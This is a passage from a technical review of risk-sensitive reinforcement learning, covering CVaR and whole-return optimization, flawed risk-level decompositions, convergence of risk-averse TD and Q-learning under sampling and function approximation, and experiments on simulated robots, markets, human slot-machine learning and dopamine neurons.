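| Distributional agent, greedy CVaR in training too | −32 | −32 |
| Standard CVaR policy gradient | −32 | −32 |
| CeSoR, the method of Greenberg and colleagues | 2 | −7 |

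Applying CVaR only after training doesn't work, because the learned distributions describe the returns the agent would get if it later acted in a risk-neutral way, and it now uses CVaR for those later actions too. Using CVaR during training as well removes this inconsistency, and Greenberg and colleagues call that version valid. But the earlier examples show that the resulting policy can still be suboptimal.

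In the maze, an agent gets a return of −32 if it avoids the guard but never reaches the target. The other agents did not need a running record to improve on this, since CeSoR did far better with a policy that also depends only on the agent's location. Their failure seems to have another cause, and Greenberg and colleagues blame "blindness to success". The standard CVaR policy gradient learns only from the worst 5% of episodes, and these never included a trip along the long path. After about ten rounds of training, nearly all of them returned exactly −32, so the gradient vanished. Greenberg and colleagues argue that distributional agents have a similar problem because they also choose actions based on the lowest returns.

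CeSoR starts with a risk-neutral objective and gradually lowers α while deliberately sampling episodes with difficult conditions. This sampling requires some control over the training environment, such as how often the guard appears.

### What a running record makes possible

*Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming* (Ávila Pires, Rowland and colleagues, 2025) combines full return distributions with a running record called "stock". The stock c starts at a value the designer chooses, which is −b for the CVaR problem, and becomes (c + r)/γ after each reward r. In each augmented state, the agent picks the action whose distribution of stock plus remaining return scores best.

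They ask for which scores this procedure finds the best policy. Two conditions are necessary and sufficient for tasks with a fixed number of steps:

- If one set of return distributions scores at least as well as another in every augmented state, it must still do so when the starting state is random.
- Multiplying all outcomes by γ must not reverse a preference.

For endless discounted tasks, the proof also requires a third condition, that the score changes by at most a fixed multiple of the average distance that outcomes move. It is not known whether this condition is necessary.

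Any expected utility meets the first condition, but discounting rules some of them out:

| Score | Fixed number of steps, γ = 1 | Fixed number of steps, γ < 1 | Endless, γ < 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean return | yes | yes | yes |
| Expected shortfall below a threshold | yes | yes | yes |
| Expected distance from a target return | yes | yes | yes |
| Probability of exceeding a threshold | yes | yes | can fail |
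| Exponential utility | yes | can fail | can fail |

Marthe and colleagues proved that in undiscounted tasks, an agent without a running record can optimize only linear and exponential utilities, even if it stores full return distributions. An agent with a record can optimize many more utilities, but not exponential utility when rewards are discounted. This is because the fading risk aversion described earlier depends on how many steps have passed, which the agent can't tell from the rescaled record. An agent that also stores the accumulated discount has this information.

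CVaR doesn't appear in the table because it fails the first condition. Ávila Pires and colleagues optimize it using the expected shortfall and a grid search over the starting record. They also prove that, for every expected utility that meets the conditions for the task, an ordinary reward on the augmented state gives the same objective. For the shortfall, this reward is γ min(c′, 0) − min(c, 0), where c′ is the new record. A standard Q-learner can then solve the inner problem without storing distributions.

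In undiscounted tasks with a fixed number of steps, distributional dynamic programming can still optimize an objective that no reward on the augmented state reproduces. This objective scores a policy 1 if its return is certain not to be negative and 0 otherwise, which is not an expected utility. The score is crude, since a 1% chance of a negative return counts as badly as a 99% chance.

### Mixtures of mean and tail

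CVaR doesn't depend on how good the outcomes above the threshold are, so an agent that maximizes it can waste reward. In the first example, gambling only after a loss has the same CVaR as always gambling, but its mean is 9.5 instead of 10. A spectral risk measure can break the tie by also giving some weight to better outcomes. For example, half the mean plus half the CVaR at α = 0.5 gives 7.5 for always gambling, 7.25 for gambling only after a loss and 6.5 for always taking the sure 4.

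*Beyond CVaR* (Moghimi and Ku, 2025) optimizes spectral risk measures of the whole return. Every spectral measure is a weighted average of CVaRs at different levels, each with its own threshold. Once the thresholds are fixed, the objective becomes the expected value of a concave utility function of the return, with a bend at each threshold. The agent finds the policy that maximizes this expected utility, using a state that includes the reward and discount accumulated so far. It then takes new thresholds from the return distribution at the start state and repeats.

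Bäuerle and Glauner earlier used general optimization methods for the outer search. Moghimi and Ku's formula is much simpler to apply, and they prove that the objective never falls from one round to the next, though it may not reach its maximum. In the first example, an agent that starts from the always-safe policy keeps the threshold of 4 for the CVaR part and keeps taking the sure 4 after a loss. Its final value is at most 6.75, compared with 7.5 for always gambling.

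### Carrying a risk level instead of a reward record

Another family of methods adds a changing risk level to the state. The risk level seems easier to handle than a running total because it stays between 0 and 1. Hau, Delage and colleagues (2023) showed in *On Dynamic Programming Decompositions of Static Risk Measures in Markov Decision Processes* that a widely used version of this approach is wrong.

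The method starts from a formula that is correct for a fixed policy. Suppose two next states are equally likely and α = 0.5. An adversary assigns a share ζ of the worst half of outcomes to the first state and 1 − ζ to the second. The formula multiplies the first state's CVaR at level ζ by ζ, multiplies the second state's CVaR at level 1 − ζ by 1 − ζ, and adds the results. The minimum of this sum over all ζ is the CVaR of the whole return.

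In 2015, Chow and colleagues proposed finding a good policy by having the agent choose the best action separately for each risk level before the adversary minimizes over ζ. This lets the agent respond to the adversary's choice, but a real policy has to be fixed before the adversary chooses, so the resulting value can be too high.

For example, a coin flip might either end the episode with 0 or lead to a choice between two actions. Action A loses 60 with probability 0.1 and otherwise gains 10. Action B loses 10 or gains 10 with equal probability. At α = 0.5, the whole-return CVaR is −6 with A and −5 with B. The adversary's best level is ζ = 0.1 against A and ζ = 0.5 against B. If the agent can respond, it uses B at ζ = 0.1 and A at ζ = 0.5, so the adversary chooses ζ = 0.35 and the calculation gives −3.5, which no policy achieves. Both actions also have a CVaR of −10 at level 0.35, so the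 agent may pick A even though its whole-return CVaR is lower.

The example uses exact risk levels, so a finer grid would not help. Hau and colleagues list several later algorithms that inherit the error, and an application to motion planning for automated vehicles. They suggest that researchers overlooked the error because the formula works for evaluating a fixed policy. Methods that track the reward earned so far are unaffected, because they maximize over both the threshold and the policy and so never swap a maximum with a minimum. In the coin-flip example, a threshold of 0 gives capped means of −6 for A and −5 for B, so the agent correctly picks B.

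### The price of optimizing the whole return

The running record can make the state space much larger. Without discounting, the total after 100 gambles that each pay 0 or 10 can take only 101 values. With γ = 0.9, every sequence of wins and losses produces a different record, so 20 gambles can produce more than a million records. The agent has to round the record or let a network generalize across it. Lim and Malik worry that the agent may need to experience the same transition many times under different thresholds. If the record doesn't affect the environment, an agent that learns from stored experience can avoid some of this repetition by replaying one transition with many different thresholds.

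The outer search adds work and another way to fail. A grid search needs upper and lower limits for the threshold, which Ávila Pires and colleagues leave to the designer case by case. Alternating between updating the policy and updating the threshold needs no limits but may stop at a poor policy.

The agent's behaviour also depends on past luck. In the second state of the first example, it takes the sure 4 when its remaining threshold is between 0 and 8 and gambles when the threshold is higher. Below 0, it is indifferent. With a starting threshold of 14, it gambles after a loss and takes the sure 4 after a win. If losses put the threshold above every total the agent can still reach, it maximizes its mean return and ignores risk. Gagne and Dayan's precommitted agent behaves the same way next to the lava.

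## Does learning still converge with sampled data and function approximation?

The convergence proofs so far mostly assume that the agent stores a separate value for every state. An agent that also tracks its past reward soon has too many states to store a value for each, so it has to share estimates between states. It also learns from single transitions, which aren't enough to estimate some risk measures directly.

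### When one transition is enough

Methods that transform the TD error can learn directly from sampled transitions. They apply the transform u before averaging, so each transition gives an unbiased estimate of the expected value of u(TD error).

The explicit formula for entropic risk, −(1/θ) log E exp(−θX), uses the opposite order, taking the logarithm after the average. Suppose an agent applies it to batches of two outcomes of the running gamble between 9 and 0, with θ = 0.1, then averages the results. A batch with two wins gives 9, a batch with two losses gives 0, and a mixed batch gives 3.52. The average is 4.01, although the true entropic value is 3.52. Batches of four reduce the bias, but the average is still 3.76.

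### Learning the exponentiated value

An agent can avoid this bias by storing x(s, a) = exp(−θQ(s, a)) instead of Q. *Non-stationary Risk-sensitive Reinforcement Learning* (2022) credits Fei and colleagues with this approach for tasks with a fixed number of steps. They take exponentials of both sides of the Bellman equation, which removes the logarithm around the average. Thoppe and colleagues do the same with discounting, and their update is

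x(s, a) ← x(s, a) + η ( exp(−θr) (minₐ′ x(s′, a′))^γ − x(s, a) )

In the running example, the good state has x = exp(−1) = 0.368. The target is x^0.9 = 0.407 after a win and 1 after a loss. The estimate settles at their average, 0.703, and −10 log 0.703 gives the correct value, 3.52.

Thoppe and colleagues prove that this update converges with probability one, even if the data come from one continuous run. Their proof follows the smallest and largest ratios of the estimates to their correct values and shows that both approach 1. The usual contraction argument doesn't work because the exact update shrinks differences between logarithms, but the agent moves x itself. For a single state that leads back to itself, with γ = 0.9, the update can push two estimates further apart when both are below about a third of the correct value. Thoppe and colleagues derive a convergence rate only for a version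 that learns a single number.

An agent that averages the logarithms instead, replacing x with x^(1−η) times the target to the power η, is not risk-averse. Taking logarithms turns this update into ordinary Q-learning, so the agent values the gamble at 4.5.

Storing exponentials also makes accuracy uneven. With rewards between −1 and 1, γ = 0.99 and θ = 0.1, x can range from e⁻¹⁰ to e¹⁰. An error of 0.00001 in x changes Q by about 2 when Q is 100, but has no noticeable effect when Q is −100.

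### Two averages at different speeds

Thoppe and colleagues' second algorithm keeps the Q-values and adds a running average g(s, a) of exp(−θ × target). After each transition, the agent moves g a little towards the new sample and Q a little towards −(1/θ) log g, so the logarithm now applies to an average over many samples.

The targets depend on Q, so g is useful only if Q hardly changes while g is averaging. Thoppe and colleagues therefore use two-timescale learning, in which the step size for Q shrinks faster than the step size for g, so that the ratio of the first to the second approaches zero. If the step size for g after n steps is n^(−b), with b between 1/2 and 1, the expected error in Q falls at least as fast as n^(−b/2), up to a constant. Reducing the error tenfold takes about 100 times as many samples when b is close to 1 and about 316 times as many when b = 0.8. The proof of this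 rate assumes a table of values and independently drawn states and actions. For a continuous run, Thoppe and colleagues prove convergence but give no rate.

The extra average also prevents the huge updates of the exponential error transform, because an average of exponentials always corresponds to a value within the range of the targets. In an earlier example with θ = 1 and a step size of 0.1, one loss moved the estimate from 9 to about −800. With the extra average, g starts at exp(−9), or about 0.0001, and the same loss raises it to about 0.1. Since −log 0.1 is about 2.3, Q moves part of the way from 9 towards 2.3.

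### Small batches as a new objective

*Risk-Averse Learning by Temporal Difference Methods with Markov Risk Measures* (Köse and Ruszczyński, 2021) handles sampling bias by changing the objective. Its main example is the mean–semideviation measure, which for rewards is the mean minus β times the average shortfall below the mean, with β between 0 and 1. At β = 1, the running gamble is worth 4.5 − 2.25 = 2.25.

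From each state it visits, the agent draws N possible next states and computes the risk measure on that batch. This gives a biased estimate of the original measure. Köse and Ruszczyński therefore define a new measure as the average result over all possible batches of size N, so each batch gives an unbiased estimate of it. The new measure is coherent if the original one is.

| Batch size N | Average batch value, entropic risk at θ = 0.1 | Average batch value, mean–semideviation at β = 1 |
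|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| 2 | 4.01 | 3.38 |
| 4 | 3.76 | 2.81 |
| No limit | 3.52 | 2.25 |

The batch size N now affects how cautious the agent is. Köse and Ruszczyński used N = 4 in their experiment because their computer had four cores. The method also needs several independent next states sampled from the same state, which a simulator can provide but real experience rarely does.

Ruszczyński and Yang later studied such batch measures more generally. In one of them, the agent draws two next states and keeps the worse one. Under this measure, the running gamble is worth 2.25, because the worse draw is 9 only when both draws win.

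### Sharing estimates between states

In linear function approximation, the agent describes each state by a few features and estimates the state's value as a weighted sum of them. It learns the weights, which all states share, so changing one weight changes the estimates of many states.

After a round of exact updates, there may be no weights that produce the new values. Köse and Ruszczyński take the closest fit, measured by squared error, with each state counted in proportion to how often the policy visits it. Their projected equation asks for estimates that this procedure leaves unchanged:

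estimates = closest fit to (reward + γ × risk-adjusted next value)

The fitting step breaks the earlier convergence argument, which used the largest difference between two sets of values. Suppose an agent visits two states equally often and estimates their values as w and 2w. If both targets are 0, the best fit is w = 0, so both estimates are 0. If both targets are 1, the best fit is w = 0.6, so the estimates are 0.6 and 1.2. Fitting therefore increases the largest difference between the two cases from 1 to 1.2.

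The root-mean-square difference, weighted by how often each state is visited, never grows in this step. In the example it falls from 1 to 0.95. Analyses of ordinary linear TD learning use this distance because averaging over next states doesn't increase it either. In the long run, each state is as common after a transition as before it. With a risk-averse valuation, learning can diverge, because the valuation treats bad next states as more likely than they are while the fit still uses the real frequencies.

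For example, suppose every reward is zero and, from either state, the next state is plain with probability 90% and special with probability 10%. The agent estimates the plain state's value as w and the special state's as 2w, so the correct w is 0. With γ = 0.99 and the expectile at κ = 0.5, suppose w is slightly negative. The special state then has the lower estimate, so the expectile weights it as if its probability were 25% instead of 10%, and the risk-adjusted next value is 1.25w. After discounting and fitting, each round multiplies w by about 1.05, so the estimates fall without limit. A risk-neutral agent would multiply w by about 0.92 and converge. The κ rule also diverges here if the agent applies it directly to TD errors, but it would converge to zero if the agent kept a separate value for each state.

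### How much risk aversion the theory allows

Köse and Ruszczyński measure risk aversion by a distortion coefficient D, the largest proportion by which the risk measure can raise or lower a transition's probability. Consider the difference between two sets of estimates. The square of its average over next states is at most the average of its squares. The distorted probabilities are at most 1 + D times the real ones, so they can raise that average of squares by at most a factor of 1 + D. Taking the square root and discounting shows that a full round multiplies the root-mean-square difference by at most γ√(1 + D). If

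γ√(1 + D) < 1

the round is a contraction and the projected equation has exactly one solution.

The condition becomes strict as γ approaches 1. The last column of this table translates it into the largest κ for which it holds whatever the transition probabilities are:

| Discount factor γ | Limit on D | Limit on D, multi-step version | Limit on κ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 1.78 | 0.67 | 0.47 |
| 0.8 | 0.56 | 0.25 | 0.22 |
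| 0.95 | 0.108 | 0.053 | 0.051 |
| 0.99 | 0.020 | 0.010 | 0.010 |

At γ = 0.95, convergence is guaranteed only for agents that treat a 1% chance of danger as at most about 1.1%. Learning may still converge for agents that exceed this limit, because the condition is sufficient but not necessary.

Under this condition, Köse and Ruszczyński prove that their sampled method converges with probability one to the solution of the projected equation. The theorem assumes a fixed policy whose state frequencies converge, unbiased estimates of risk, suitably shrinking step sizes and weights that stay bounded. Restricting the weights to a bounded region ensures the last assumption holds. Their multi-step version also adjusts the estimates of earlier states after each prediction error, as standard TD(λ) does. This version solves a different projected equation and requires the stricter condition γ(1 + D)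 < 1.

Köse and Ruszczyński's method computes the risk at each state first and then uses the ordinary difference between target and estimate to change the weights. The κ rule transforms that difference, which gives a different answer when states share an estimate. Suppose the agent visits two states equally often and has a single estimate for both. One state always gives a reward of 4 and the other always gives 0. Köse and Ruszczyński's method settles at 2, the average. The κ rule with κ = 0.5 settles at 1, although neither state involves any risk, because it weights the errors caused by sharing an estimate as if they came from random rewards.

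### The transport experiment

Köse and Ruszczyński tested their method on a fleet of 200 vehicles at 50 locations. Random demand for transport between locations arrives at every stage, and any demand the fleet can't serve is lost. The agent decides which vehicles to move, loaded or empty. There are about 10⁵² ways to distribute the vehicles, so the agent uses a linear estimate with one weight per location.

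The agents trained for 20,000 stages in each of nine settings, which combined three discount factors (0.95, 0.8 and 0.6) with three values of λ (0, 0.5 and 0.9). λ controls how far back each temporal difference error affects earlier predictions. The risk-averse agent used mean–semideviation at β = 1 with batches of four samples, and the risk-neutral agent averaged four samples. In many of the settings, the risk-averse agent earned a higher long-run average profit than the risk-neutral agent. Large λ caused problems, and in one case the method failed.

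Köse and Ruszczyński also compared early results at γ = 0.95 over 207 runs of 200 stages each. The risk-averse agent tended to earn more, most clearly at low λ.

Köse and Ruszczyński investigated why a risk-averse agent earned more on average, using a version of the problem with 12 vehicles at three locations. This version has only 91 states, so they could compare the linear estimates with a full table of values. For a short-sighted policy that considers only immediate profit, the final mean squared error of the linear estimates was twice as large for the risk-neutral values as for the risk-averse ones. They then used each set of estimates to choose a new policy. The risk-neutral policy earned less than the short-sighted one, while the risk-averse policy earned slightly more. They suggest that risk aversion made the method less sensitive to poor approximation.

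The theory does not cover most of this experiment. The theorem assumes a fixed policy and shrinking step sizes, but the agents changed their policy while learning and used a constant step size. With batches of four and β = 1, D can be as high as 0.75, so the conditions guarantee a unique solution only for γ = 0.6 and λ = 0.

### Long-run reward as an eigenvalue

With exponential utility and no discounting, an agent can avoid the limit on risk aversion by maximizing the risk-adjusted reward per step in an endless task. This is the value that the entropic risk of the total reward over n steps, divided by n, approaches as n grows. Some stationary policy is optimal even among policies that use the full history.

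For a fixed policy, let Z(s) be the average of exp(−θ × total reward) over the next n steps from state s. Adding one more step at the start multiplies the vector Z by a fixed matrix, whose entries are the transition probabilities times exp(−θ × reward). After many steps, each further multiplication scales Z by nearly the same factor λ, the matrix's largest eigenvalue. The risk-adjusted reward per step is then −(1/θ) log λ. Z also becomes nearly proportional to the corresponding eigenvector, which gives the relative values of the states.

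Suppose a good state gives a reward of 9 per step and a bad state gives 0, with θ = 0.1. If each next state is equally likely to be good or bad, the eigenvalue λ is 0.703 and the reward per step is worth 3.52, as in the running gamble. If the agent instead stays in its current state with probability 0.9, the average reward is still 4.5, but runs of bad states last longer, so λ rises to 0.908 and the reward per step is worth only 0.97.

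Power iteration finds the eigenvalue by repeatedly multiplying a list by the matrix and dividing the result by its largest entry. In the second case, starting from (1, 1), the divisors are 1, 0.941, 0.920 and 0.912, and they approach 0.908. The division keeps the numbers from shrinking toward zero or growing without bound, and it doesn't affect the relative values because they matter only up to a common factor.

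Vivek Borkar's *Q-learning for risk-sensitive control* (2002) turned this procedure into a learning rule. The agent learns exponentiated Q-values from sampled transitions and divides each target by the current value of one fixed state and action. Borkar proved that the estimates converge but did not establish how quickly.

*Finite Time Analysis of Risk-Sensitive RL via Noisy Power Iteration* (Mirza, Murthy and colleagues, 2026) gives such a bound. Its algorithm holds the old list fixed while it estimates the result of one multiplication from many transitions, then rescales the result and repeats. The data can come from one continuous run. The algorithm needs about 1/ε² samples to reach an expected error of ε, ignoring logarithmic factors and constants that depend on the problem.

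The proof measures error by the ratios between entries, since only these matter. Repeated multiplication shrinks such errors, but sampling noise adds to each entry and can distort the ratios badly if an entry is close to zero. Mirza and colleagues therefore need several assumptions:

- Under every stationary policy, the agent can get from any state to any other, and its visits don't follow a fixed cycle.
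- Every state has some chance of leading back to itself. A designer can arrange this by making the agent occasionally stay where it is.
- For Q-learning, the exploring agent tries every action in every state.
- The features divide the states (or state–action pairs, for Q-learning) into separate groups, each with one learned weight.

The last assumption is much more restrictive than that of Köse and Ruszczyński, whose features can overlap. The constants can also be very large, because they depend on how many multiplications it takes before every entry influences every other. For Q-learning, the proven upper bound on this number can grow exponentially with the number of states. If the groups are coarse, the algorithm finds the eigenvalue of the approximate problem. Mirza and colleagues bound the difference between this and the true eigenvalue in terms of how well the features can represent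 the eigenvector.

Another paper, *Two-timescale variational Q-learning for ergodic risk-sensitive control of Markov chains* (2026), applies two-timescale learning to this long-run criterion.

### Neural networks

None of these convergence theorems covers a typical neural network. Ruszczyński and Yang have one result that doesn't require linear features. They prove that repeated exact fitting with a fixed policy converges if γ√(1 + D) < 1 and the set of possible value functions is closed and convex. A convex set contains the average of any two of its functions, but the set a fixed-size network can represent generally doesn't, because representing the average of two networks can take a larger one. For their sampled TD method, they still assume linear features.

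They also note that even after a policy has been evaluated well, an agent that picks actions by looking one step ahead can favor actions that seem good only because of small errors in its value estimates. In their simulated underwater robot task, this made the new policy worse than the old one in some states, so they searched within a family of policies with a few adjustable parameters and looked several steps ahead.

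The evidence for neural networks comes from experiments. Udovichenko and colleagues successfully trained networks with the convex exponential loss on simulated trading tasks, even at high risk aversion. Noorani and colleagues combined an exponentiated value estimate with a separately learned policy, which can be a neural network. They trained the agent to balance a pole of length 0.5 on a moving cart. When they tested it with lengths from 0.2 to 0.8, its performance held up better than a risk-neutral agent's. Such a test can't confirm that the values have converged to the intended risk measure, because an agent may also become more cautious if its learning rule treats approximation errors as risk.

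## What policies and behaviour do experiments find?

In almost every published experiment, agents trained with a risk-averse rule act more cautiously than risk-neutral ones. This is weak evidence about what the agents optimize, because optimizing nested risk, optimizing whole-return risk and a bias towards low estimates can all make an agent cautious. A stronger test would measure the risk of complete runs and check whether another policy scores better on the intended measure.

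### An artificial stock market

Neuneier and Mihatsch tested the κ rule on an artificial stock whose price moves between 1 and 2. The price tends to rise, but the higher it gets, the more likely a sudden fall becomes. At each step the agent chooses between the stock and cash, and pays a fee to move from cash into the stock. The agent learned a table of values from 2,000 simulated prices.

As κ increased, the agent bought in fewer situations. At κ = 0.3, its policy changed only when it held cash. At 0.8, it also became more cautious about keeping stock it already held, and at 0.9 it invested in only five cases.

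Neuneier and Mihatsch also simulated 10,000 runs from a state where a crash was likely and compared the discounted returns for κ = 0, 0.2 and 0.4. A higher κ led to fewer losses, while the positive returns did not differ significantly.

Improving the worst returns while leaving the others unchanged would raise the mean, but the policy for κ = 0 is supposed to have the highest mean already. Either the good returns fell by too little to notice, or the agent with κ = 0 had not quite learned the best policy. The experiment shows that a nested objective improved the lower tail of the whole return in this market, but not how close that tail came to the best achievable one, because the comparison included only policies from the κ rule.

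### A windy gridworld and a choice between two arms

*Model-Free Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning* tests its sigmoid rule in a small grid. The agent has 25 steps to reach a reward of 1, and it loses 1 for every step in water. At each step, wind has a 50% chance of pushing it one square in a random direction. Neural-network agents were trained at five values of β from −0.8 (risk-averse) to 0.8 (risk-seeking), and each policy was then run 1,000 times.

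The share of time agents spent in water rose steadily with β. Risk-averse agents took the longest route, far from the water, while risk-seeking agents took the shortest, right beside it. The risk-neutral agent took a middle route and had the highest average return. The agent with β = −0.8 spent the least time in water but sometimes failed to reach the goal, so its average return was slightly lower than the risk-neutral agent's.

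The risk-averse agents were not meant to optimize average return or time in water, and almost any rule that gives more weight to bad surprises would reduce the time in water. The same runs could provide a better test if the researchers calculated the entropic risk of the return for all five policies at each level of risk aversion. The agent with β = −0.8 should then score best at θ = 0.8, apart from differences due to discounting.

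The task was also unlikely to reveal the sigmoid rule's main flaw, that a larger prize can lower the learned value. At β = −0.8, the transform's output starts to fall only when a good surprise exceeds 1.6, and few surprises are likely to be that large when the only prize is 1.

A second experiment comes closer to measuring a certainty equivalent. Agents chose twenty times between an arm with a fixed reward and an arm with a Gaussian reward with variance 0.5. The fixed reward and the risky arm's mean changed between episodes, so agents had to learn them by trying both arms. At β = −1, the entropic value of the risky arm is 0.25 below its mean, so an agent that has learned the mean should be indifferent between the arms when the fixed reward is 0.25 below that mean.

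The point of indifference mostly moved in the expected direction as β changed, but the paper doesn't compare the size of the shift with this prediction. The two risk-averse agents also chose almost at random over a wide range of payoffs, and the paper has no clear explanation for this. The agent with β = 0 was slightly risk-averse, and the paper suggests that noisy exploration during training was the cause. The agents were versions of R2D2, which normally compresses its values. If these versions did too, that could also have made them risk-averse about gains.

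### Pessimism in simulated robots

Clavier, Rachelson and colleagues (2024), in *Bootstrapping Expectiles in Reinforcement Learning*, use expectiles partly to prevent overestimation. TD3, a standard algorithm for continuous control, trains two networks to estimate Q-values and uses the lower estimate in its targets. Clavier and colleagues instead train a single network with an expectile loss. They tried κ = 0, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6 on five simulated robots, with ten training runs for each. These are the mean returns:

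| Robot task | TD3, two networks | One network, κ = 0 | One network, best κ | One network, automatic κ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 3,650 | 1,900 | 4,460 | 4,270 |
| HalfCheetah | 10,910 | 10,360 | 10,420 | 10,400 |
| Hopper | 2,880 | 2,022 | 3,100 | 3,030 |
| Walker | 2,950 | 2,350 | 3,220 | 3,020 |
| HumanoidStandup | 110,100 | 108,700 | 119,700 | 114,300 |

If learning worked perfectly, κ = 0 would already give the highest possible mean return, so risk aversion could not raise it. The improvement must therefore come from better learning. The physics in these simulators is deterministic, so the environment has almost no risk for the expectile to penalize. The errors it weights unequally come mostly from the learner's changing and imprecise estimates, and the downward bias from this weighting offsets the learner's tendency to overestimate.

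The "best κ" column somewhat overstates the method's performance, because it shows the best of four settings for each robot, selected after the fact. The automatic version avoids this by raising the probability of a value of κ after an episode with a higher return than the previous one. It therefore tunes κ for ordinary return rather than treating it as a preference about risk.

Clavier and colleagues also tested the trained agents on altered robots. They varied one, two or three physical properties, such as friction or torso mass, which gave 10, 100 or 1,000 combinations. They averaged the return over 30 trials for each combination and called the lowest average the worst case. The expectile agent had a better worst case than TD3 in all 15 tests and a better overall mean in 13. In the Walker test that varied only friction, the worst case was 2,770 for the expectile agent and 680 for TD3.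 In the Ant test that varied three properties, it was −940 for the expectile agent and −990 for TD3, a difference far smaller than the margin of error.

Lower expectiles tended to give better worst cases and higher ones better means, as expected from a trade-off between risk and return. But averaging over 30 trials hides the unlucky trials within each combination, so the worst case here is not the lower tail of the return in any one environment.

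Clavier and colleagues support their method by citing a link between expectiles and an adversary, but that link doesn't explain the robustness either. The adversary can only change the probabilities of transitions that are already possible, whereas a heavier torso leads to next states that the original simulator would never produce. The cautious policies may tolerate such changes better, or they may be better trained.

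The theory fits more closely if the physical properties also vary during training, a technique called domain randomization. The agent doesn't observe these properties, so the next state is uncertain to it. Adding the expectile to domain randomization improved the worst case in 10 of the 15 tests. The combination also had a better worst case than M2TD3, an algorithm designed for robustness, in 9 tests, although several margins were small. The fit is still inexact because the adversary in the theory can choose a new distortion at every step, while a robot's mass stays the same throughout an episode.

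### Learning about slot machines

In 2012, Yael Niv and colleagues tested whether the κ rule describes human learning. Sixteen people played slot machines on a screen while in a brain scanner. One machine always paid 20 cents, another always paid 40, and a risky one paid 0 or 40 with equal probability. The players had to learn these payoffs from experience.

Researchers compared ordinary TD learning, TD learning with a nonlinear utility for money, and the κ rule, implemented as separate learning rates for good and bad surprises. Mahajan and Seymour (2026) report in *Natural and engineered safe reinforcement learning* that the model with separate learning rates fit best. People who learned faster from bad surprises were more risk-averse.

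The machine that always paid 40 cents helps to distinguish the last two models. Under the κ rule, if someone learns 1.5 times as fast from bad surprises as from good ones, the value of the risky machine settles at 16 cents. A utility function that assigns 40 cents a value of 32 also gives the risky machine a value of 16, but it lowers the value of the sure 40 cents to 32, while the κ rule leaves it at 40.

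Brain activity was consistent with this result. The researchers used signals from the nucleus accumbens, a region involved in reward learning, to estimate the value each person had learned for each machine. The estimated value of the risky machine varied with the person's willingness to play it.

The experiment provides little evidence about risk over several steps, because each trial ended with a single payoff, so nested risk and whole-return risk were the same.

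### The investment game

To study decisions with later consequences, Shen and colleagues had 30 people play 80 rounds of an investment game with three decisions per round. For each decision, people put 0, 1, 2 or 3 euros into a stock, and the amount also determined which of seven states they moved to. Always investing 2 or 3 euros led to a path with a mean total of 90 per round and a standard deviation of 14.9, while always investing 0 or 1 led to a path with a mean of −9.75 and a standard deviation of 6.9. Seventeen people mainly took the first path, six mainly the second, and seven had no clear preference.

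The researchers fitted ordinary Q-learning and two other models, one that transforms the reward and one that transforms the TD error. Both transforms were power functions with separate parameters for positive and negative inputs. The researchers compared the models using the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), which penalizes extra parameters and is lower for better models. The BIC was 500.14 lower than Q-learning's for the model that transforms the TD error, and 23.10 lower for the model that transforms the reward.

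The reward model has seven parameters and the error model six, but one of the seven is redundant because doubling all transformed rewards and halving the sensitivity of choices to value leaves every choice probability unchanged. If the scores are totals over all 30 people, this redundancy worsens the reward model's score by about 164 points, and without it the error model would still score better by more than 300 points. But Shen and colleagues don't give a score for the κ rule, which is a special case of their error model. The error model's advantage may therefore come from separate learning rates, the curved transform or both.

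For most people, the fitted curve flattened as prediction errors grew in either direction. Prospect theory gives the value of gains and losses the same shape, and Shen and colleagues call the result consistent with that theory. The agreement is only partial, because an error transform of this shape makes a learner underweight small chances of a gain, whereas people overweight them in prospect theory.

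The choices of the six people on the losing path are also hard to explain by aversion to risk in the total payoff. Even five standard deviations below its mean, the first path pays 15.5, more than the second path pays on average. Shen and colleagues estimate that the people on the losing path and those without a clear preference understated the chance of rewards by about 10% on average. These people may instead have reacted to the risk of single investments, or never worked out how each investment affected later states. A flexible transform could fit their choices in either case.

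Brain scans showed that the model's TD errors correlated with activity in the ventral striatum, which contains the nucleus accumbens. However, the TD errors also correlated strongly with the rewards (above 0.7), so this activity could reflect either a prediction error or simply a response to reward. The model's Q-values correlated with activity in the striatum, cingulate cortex and insula, while Q-values from ordinary Q-learning did not correlate with activity anywhere, even at a lenient threshold.

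Brain-imaging data are poor at distinguishing between learning rules. Wilson and Niv (2015), in *Is Model Fitting Necessary for Model-Based fMRI?*, found that even large errors in a person's estimated learning rate barely change the imaging results.

Shen and colleagues conclude that a nonlinear response to TD errors can produce risk sensitivity without a separate neural signal for variance, but the brain may have one anyway. In *The Anterior Insula Processes a Time-Resolved Subjective Risk Prediction Error*, Kim, Hellrung and colleagues (2025) asked 41 people to rate cues and outcomes. They found that activity in the anterior insula followed errors in people's predictions of risk, which are separate from errors in their predictions of reward.

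### Neurons with different asymmetries

Dopamine neurons fire more when an outcome is better than expected and less when it is worse, so their firing resembles a TD error. In 2020, Will Dabney, Zeb Kurth-Nelson and colleagues reported that individual dopamine neurons in mice differ in the reward at which they switch from firing less to firing more. Neurons that responded more strongly to good surprises than to bad ones tended to switch at larger rewards. This would happen if each neuron's prediction came from the κ rule with its own κ, so that the neurons together represented a distribution of rewards.

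*Distributional reinforcement learning in prefrontal cortex* (2024) found a similar pattern in single neurons in the anterior cingulate cortex of primates. These neurons also differed consistently in how fast they learned from positive and negative errors. This tests the theory more directly than unequal responses do, because a neuron could respond unequally to positive and negative errors without learning from them unequally.

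When neurons differ in their asymmetry, an animal's attitude to risk depends on how the rest of its brain combines their predictions. For a fair gamble between 0 and 10, neurons with κ at 0.5, 0 and −0.5 would learn values of 2.5, 5 and 7.5. An animal that acts on the average of the three is risk-neutral, while one that gives more weight to the lowest value is risk-averse.

*Striatal Gradient in Value-Decay Explains Regional Differences in Dopamine Patterns* (2025) describes a model in which two pathways in the striatum have different asymmetries in how they weight good and bad surprises. In one version, both pathways learn from a single error that depends on the sum of their values. If the asymmetries are mirror images of each other, this sum settles at the mean, even though each pathway weights good and bad surprises unequally.

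### Other causes of the same behaviour

A risk-neutral learner can look risk-averse because it stops collecting information after bad luck. Suppose it values both the machine that always pays 20 cents and the risky machine at 20, and always picks the machine with the higher value. With a step size of 0.1, one payoff of 0 lowers the risky machine's value to 18. The learner then never plays that machine again, so its estimate stays too low. Niv and colleagues reduced this problem by including trials with only one machine on offer, so people had to keep sampling the risky one.

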